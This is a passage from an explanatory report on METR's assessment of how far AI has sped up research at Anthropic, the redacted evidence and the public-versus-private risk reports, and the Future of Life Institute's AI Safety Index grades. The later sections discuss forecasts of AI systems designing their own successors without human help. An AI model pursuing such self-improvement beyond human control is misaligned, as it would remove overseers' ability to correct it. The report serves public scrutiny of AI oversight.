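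METR could test the first, because it had the figures for training compute. Compute had been growing throughout, so growth alone cannot explain why progress sped up. The growth would have had to become faster. Suppose that in the earlier period Anthropic quadrupled its training compute each year, which added 5 index points, and that better methods added another 5. To reach 19 points a year through compute alone, with methods still adding 5, it would need 14 points from compute. Each quadrupling adds 5 points, so annual growth would have to be

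$$4^{14/5} \approx 48$$

times. A change from quadrupling to nearly fiftyfold growth would be obvious in the company's training records, even if the invented numbers are well off.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is one of its most useful findings because it needed both the models' test scores, which showed that something had changed, and the compute records, which ruled out the most obvious cause. Outsiders cannot repeat the check without those records. Faster growth in the compute used for experiments, or for running AI agents, could still have contributed to the acceleration.

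### The share due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Nobody can observe the same company over the same months without AI, so any such figure depends heavily on judgement.

The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers rather than contributing on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff's informal estimates, which averaged about twelvefold, very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company.

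The twelvefold estimate could still be accurate for individuals. Suppose that half of a research project's time goes on writing code and analysing results, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the whole project goes

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

times as fast. Even so, twelvefold is far above the usual answer. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that the typical respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR had doubts about even that.

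In this example, infinitely fast AI would at most double the speed of the project, because the experiments would still take just as long. Further acceleration would require faster experiments, or methods that need fewer of them. METR therefore looked for bottlenecks. It saw no evidence that limits on better methods, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge what happens next.

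### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also used its access to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the baseline was how fast the work would go without AI. A doubling would have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

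METR could also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it seemed "plausible" that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

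KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's public judgement matched its central estimate, and the company had reasons for leaning towards a lower number. But 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

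METR's October estimate does not settle whether AI has doubled the pace. If the company is moving at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI, so AI is multiplying the pace by $2/1.2$, or about 1.7. If the acceleration is threefold, the same calculation gives $3/1.4$, or about 2.1. Both figures should be a little higher, because AI was already giving some help in the earlier period. METR was therefore right to say only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold.

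METR's review of the February report mainly examined Anthropic's argument, including its survey of 16 staff. METR doubted the survey partly because its own earlier research had found that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. In November METR could also judge how fast the company was probably moving, because it had access to the underlying data.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

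METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration in public. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal given the stakes.

McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. He argued that helping competitors go faster would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

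His argument is reasonable for training methods, because a method that doubles one company's progress could do the same for another with weaker safeguards. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold evidence from everyone outside the company except METR. A regulator could read the full text under a duty of confidentiality, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena it if necessary. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and readers cannot tell which redactions were made for which reason.

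Brinsa objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had made a more general case before the report came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. An accountant can certify a company's accounts without publishing every receipt because other accountants would have applied the same rules. METR had no such rules, so other researchers need to see the evidence before they can say whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

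McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's figures with METR's, but agreement would add little because both used the same records, and a detailed disagreement would be more useful.

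Other readers focused on what might happen next. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put Anthropic less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors without human help. He also quoted Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. METR's finding supports taking these forecasts seriously, especially as some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

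But a year of faster growth is limited evidence for a forecast, and the forecasts assume that no bottleneck will appear. METR reported only that it had not found one. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI would have to do so before it could replace the researchers.

Anthropic had reasons to want either a higher or a lower figure, so readers can't assume which it preferred. It was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and rapid progress could attract investors. But rapid progress could also alarm regulators, particularly after the company's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

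### Nine companies graded from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute asks how responsibly each company behaves overall. Its reviewers rely on published material and a survey of the companies, so they can assess developers that would never invite METR in. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the summer edition, appeared in July and has 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, with 6 indicators;
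- current harms, with 9;
- safety frameworks, with 4;
- existential safety, with 4;
- governance and accountability, with 4;
- information sharing, with 10.

The grades follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0, with pluses and minuses in between.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
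| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | D- |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below 2.3, the value of a C+. The score gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is slightly larger than the one between Z.ai and xAI, yet only the second pair received different grades. Scores are therefore better than grades for comparing companies, though differences of a few hundredths can be ignored.

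The overall score also hides the weakest results. The equal-weight average of Anthropic's six domain grades is about 2.6, close to its published score, so its good marks for openness and governance apparently offset a D+ on existential safety. If each company instead received its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Someone worried about catastrophe would find that ranking more useful than the one by overall score, which better suits someone choosing a supplier.

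The index is most useful as a record of companies' promises. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone can check this by comparing old and new policies. An assessor inside one company might not notice that its competitors were doing the same.

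Published material is a much worse guide to whether a safeguard works. In July, Anthropic received a B- for current harms. The Next Web reported that in August the company disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters and the existence of Model 2. The reviewers could not have counted either one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

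A company can also improve its grade by publishing more, without becoming safer. This is partly deliberate, since openness lets others find faults, but it makes low grades ambiguous. DeepSeek's F could mean that its safeguards are poor or that it has said very little about them. An outsider often can't tell which, and a customer or regulator might reasonably treat either as a reason for caution.

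### Coverage of compute, models and plans

METR came closest to combining all three kinds of evidence, at Anthropic, but only to answer questions about the pace of research. Neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute tried to calculate a compute residual or search for undisclosed models.

| Assessment | Compute | Models | Plans | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers | Not a main subject | Tests of the best internal models, with their raw reasoning | Information on the pace of progress | Published sources and tests of public models |
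| METR on Anthropic | Training compute and how efficiently Anthropic used its chips | Test scores for released and unreleased models | Internal forecasts and interviews | The reasoning METR could publish, but little of the strongest evidence |
| AI Safety Index | Not one of the six domains | Published tests and reported harms | Safety frameworks and public commitments | Most of the sources, though the grades depend on the reviewers' judgement |
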